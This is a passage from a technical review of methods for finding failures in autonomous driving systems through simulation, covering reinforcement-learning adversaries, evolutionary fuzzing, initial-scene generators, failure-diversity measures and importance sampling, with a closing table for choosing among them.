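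Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated the comparison on the same three routes, with 20 four-hour runs per method on each. They discovered that a setting in the published code changed how the program detected collisions. By default, the random baseline relied on distances between objects, which often stayed slightly above zero in a real collision. MORLOT also used the simulator's collision sensors. The table gives the average number of violations per run:

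| Route | MORLOT | Random, distances only | Random, with sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 1.70 | 6.20 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 5.50 | 15.35 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 1.10 | 5.30 |

Giamattei and colleagues found no significant difference between the two methods when both ran with the sensors on. The apparent three- to fivefold advantage came from how the program counted.

They also worked out why MORLOT had learned so little. Each row of its tables corresponded to one exact combination of values for 19 mostly continuous quantities, so the agent rarely met the same state twice. It also chose which requirement to attack based on the size of the latest reward. After covering the easy requirements, it spent the remaining time trying to make the ego car hit fixed objects such as traffic signs, which never happened in these runs.

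Giamattei and colleagues then trained a deep Q-network with the single goal of making the ego hit the vehicle in front. It caused about twice as many collisions as random testing on the straight and right-turn routes. The four hours included its training, so the comparison is fair. For the first 50 minutes, while the agent was mostly exploring, it did no better than random testing. A Q-table with the same goal never did better than random testing, so narrowing the goal wasn't enough without the network.

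On the left turn, the network caused fewer collisions than random testing. The network's reward at each step was one divided by the distance to the ego, with a million for a collision. The car in front learned to steer back towards the ego, which shortened the distance without causing a crash. Random testing benefited from the road layout because its small steering commands tended to cancel out, so the car in front went straight into an obstacle at the start of the bend and often blocked the ego's lane.

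Giamattei and colleagues suggest describing the cars' positions relative to each other, holding each action for several steps, and letting the agent choose whole manoeuvres such as a lane change. Only four of the 17 actions changed the front car's steering or throttle, each by a small amount.

### Searching for failures that are the ego's fault

*ADVFUZZ* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) combines evolutionary search with cars that react to the ego. These cars follow a behaviour tree, a structured set of hand-written rules, instead of a learned policy. A car slows down when the ego is behind it, moves over when the ego is alongside, and overtakes when the ego is ahead in the next lane. The search chooses the starting positions, the ego's destination, the weather and the time of day. A program then discards collisions that the other cars caused.

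The ego was Baidu's Apollo 8.0, an industrial driving system. Each method ran for 12 hours on a two-lane urban road, and the figures are averages over three repetitions:

| Method | Simulations | Violations | Ego's fault | Minutes per ego fault | Types of ego fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 900 | 92 | 5 | 144.5 | 2 |
| NSGAII-DT (evolutionary) | 922 | 211 | 13 | 55.4 | 2 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 566 | 260 | 37 | 19.6 | 5 |
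| AutoFuzz | 917 | 163 | 28 | 26.2 | 6 |
| AdvFuzz | 708 | 540 | 470 | 1.5 | 10 |

The behaviour tree probably accounts for most of AdvFuzz's success. AdvFuzz found its first ego fault after 3.2 minutes on average, or about three simulations, when evolution had hardly begun. Lu and colleagues didn't test the same reactive cars from random starting positions, which would have separated the tree's effect from evolution's. That setup would also be a good baseline for an ado agent, since the cars react to the ego and need no training.

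The count of 470 is less certain than it looks because a program judged fault for AdvFuzz, while people judged it for the rival methods. The program was 92% accurate in a check of 268 violations. The published error rates are consistent with 101 of these being broken rules that needed no decision about blame. If so, the program was right on about 87% of the remaining 167, which were collisions.

The program also counts hitting a car that has just finished changing lanes as the ego's fault, even if the ego had no time to brake. Some of the failures may be such collisions. When Lu and colleagues doubled the length of the zones in which the cars react, giving the ego more room to respond, ego faults fell from 470 to 129.

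### Changing the start instead of the behaviour

In the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, the ego vehicle never moves in about 20% of recordings, and 30% begin with no other road user within 10 m. An adversary that starts from such a scene has few opportunities to create a dangerous situation. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes*, therefore leave every car's driving program unchanged and train a generator, AdvScene, to choose the position and heading of one extra vehicle. AdvScene first learns from recorded traffic, and reinforcement learning then adjusts its placements according to what happens in simulation.

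Across 12 combinations of driving programs, the car being tested caused a collision in 0.97% of AdvScene's scenarios, compared with 0.15% of the recorded ones. Without reinforcement learning, the generator had to make about eight attempts per scene and keep the one with the worst outcome to match AdvScene's rate.

That comparison overstates the effect of reinforcement learning, because the untuned generator also lacked a setting that gives the ego a distant destination. With that setting alone, the rate was 0.38%, so reinforcement learning raised it by a factor of about 2.6. SceneControl, a competing method that places the extra vehicle within 10 m of the ego, reached 0.87%, and its difference from the reinforcement learning result is within the margin of error. However, its scenes were less realistic, and 16% of its vehicles overlapped another at the start, compared with 9% for AdvScene.

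At a rate of 0.97%, finding one failure takes about 100 simulations, far more than a successful ado agent needs. But these failures occur without hostile driving, so engineers are less likely to dismiss them. Wu and colleagues tuned the generator separately for each combination of driving programs and report that the tuning doesn't transfer to unseen combinations. The generator may therefore need retraining for a new version of the ego.

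### Why an agent repeats itself

An ado agent gets the same reward for every crash it causes, even if it keeps repeating the same manoeuvre. Once one manoeuvre works, the agent uses it more often and gets better at it with the extra data, while its estimates for other manoeuvres stay poor. Giamattei and colleagues' network did this on the straight and right-turn routes, where it mostly drove the front car into obstacles on the right, leaving the car's tail sticking out into the ego's lane.

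Counting failures hides this. *Dynasto* (2026) reduces roughly 200 unique failures per driving system to about 12 patterns by grouping similar ones. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) also groups failures by their recorded runs, then measures how evenly they fall into the groups with entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where pᵢ is the share of failures in group i. If 100 failures split evenly among four groups, H is 2 bits. If 97 are in one group and the others have one each, H is 0.24 bits, which is close to having a single group. By this measure, Corso and colleagues' reward for dissimilar trajectories raised the variety of their 25 failures from 0 to 1.36 bits.

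The result depends on how the tester groups the failures, so the tester should use the same features and settings for every method. Guo and colleagues list policy entropy, the randomness of the agent's actions, among their measures. Policy entropy can't replace the entropy of the failures, because an agent may vary its actions and still cause the same crash every time.

The groups also help decide when to stop. The share of failures that are alone in their group estimates the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. If three of 200 failures are alone, that chance is about 1.5%, and more runs with the same agent are unlikely to reveal much, though a different agent might still find new kinds.

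Testers can get different agents by changing the reward. *AED* (2025) has large language models write three reward functions, aimed at collisions on the tested car's left, right and rear, and trains a separate adversary with each. Within three training runs, the adversaries found all or nearly all of the three types. A rival method that reused one hand-written reward found a narrower range. The comparison favours AED because its rewards target the same three types that the study counts. Still, a tester who knows which kinds of failure matter can also use rewards that target them.

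Another remedy is to retrain the agent after the engineers repair the ego. If the repair will take weeks, the tester can temporarily forbid the ado from making the manoeuvre and train a new agent in the meantime.

### Finding failures and estimating how often they occur

Unlike a count of failures, importance sampling can estimate how often the ego would crash in ordinary traffic. It uses deliberately dangerous tests, and the tester must know how likely each behaviour is both in natural traffic and in the test:

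$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here Iᵢ is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, p is the probability of the other cars' behaviour in natural traffic, and q is its probability in the test. If a cut-in happens once in 10,000 opportunities on real roads and once in 10 opportunities in the test, each test crash that follows a cut-in counts as a thousandth of a crash.

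In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a network to decide when a surrounding car should make an adversarial move and with what probability. The surrounding cars mostly drive naturally. On a simulated two-lane highway, the car being tested crashed in 0.32% of 400-metre drives, about 20,000 times its rate in natural traffic. After weighting the results to correct for the added adversarial moves, the estimated crash rate agreed with the natural rate of 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ per drive.

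The method needed an average of 91,000 tests to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, compared with 190 million in natural traffic. At 90% confidence, ordinary sampling needs 1.645²/(0.3² × 1.58 × 10⁻⁷) tests, which is 190 million and would produce about 30 crashes. These figures exclude training, but Feng and colleagues used the same trained traffic, unchanged, to test a second driving model and still needed about a thousand times fewer tests than in natural traffic.

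An ordinary ado agent can't produce such an estimate. If it always brakes in some state, the sample will contain no crashes that result from changing lanes there, and weighting can't add them. The estimate also depends on a realistic model of natural traffic. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead selects cases from a large study of real driving and aims to represent ordinary conditions while covering high-risk ones.

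Feng and colleagues' training technique could also help ado agents. They remove every moment without danger from the training data. In one experiment, they trained surrounding cars to cause crashes, with a reward of 20 for a crash and nothing otherwise, and this filtering removed 99.3% of the steps. Ordinary PPO made no progress on the task, while PPO trained only on the dangerous moments learned to raise the crash rate.

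### A guide to choosing

A thousand random runs at 30 seconds each take just over eight hours, so a tester can measure how often random runs fail overnight. If another method still looks worthwhile, the tester should run each candidate several times, with the same number of hours (including training), the same ado rules and the same collision detection.

| Conditions | Method to try first |
|---|---|
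| Random runs already produce many valid failures | Random sampling, until engineers have repaired the common faults |
| The tester can describe the dangerous manoeuvre with a few settings | Cross-entropy search over those settings |
| Simple rules can make the other cars react, and the roads, weather and starting positions vary widely | Evolutionary search or fuzzing with reactive cars |
| Failures are rare, need a sequence of reactions to the ego, and the tester will reuse the agent on many versions | An ado agent trained by reinforcement learning |
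| The other cars must drive normally, and simulation is fast enough for about 100 runs per failure | A generator of initial scenes |
| The question is how often the ego will crash in ordinary traffic | Importance sampling with a realistic traffic model |
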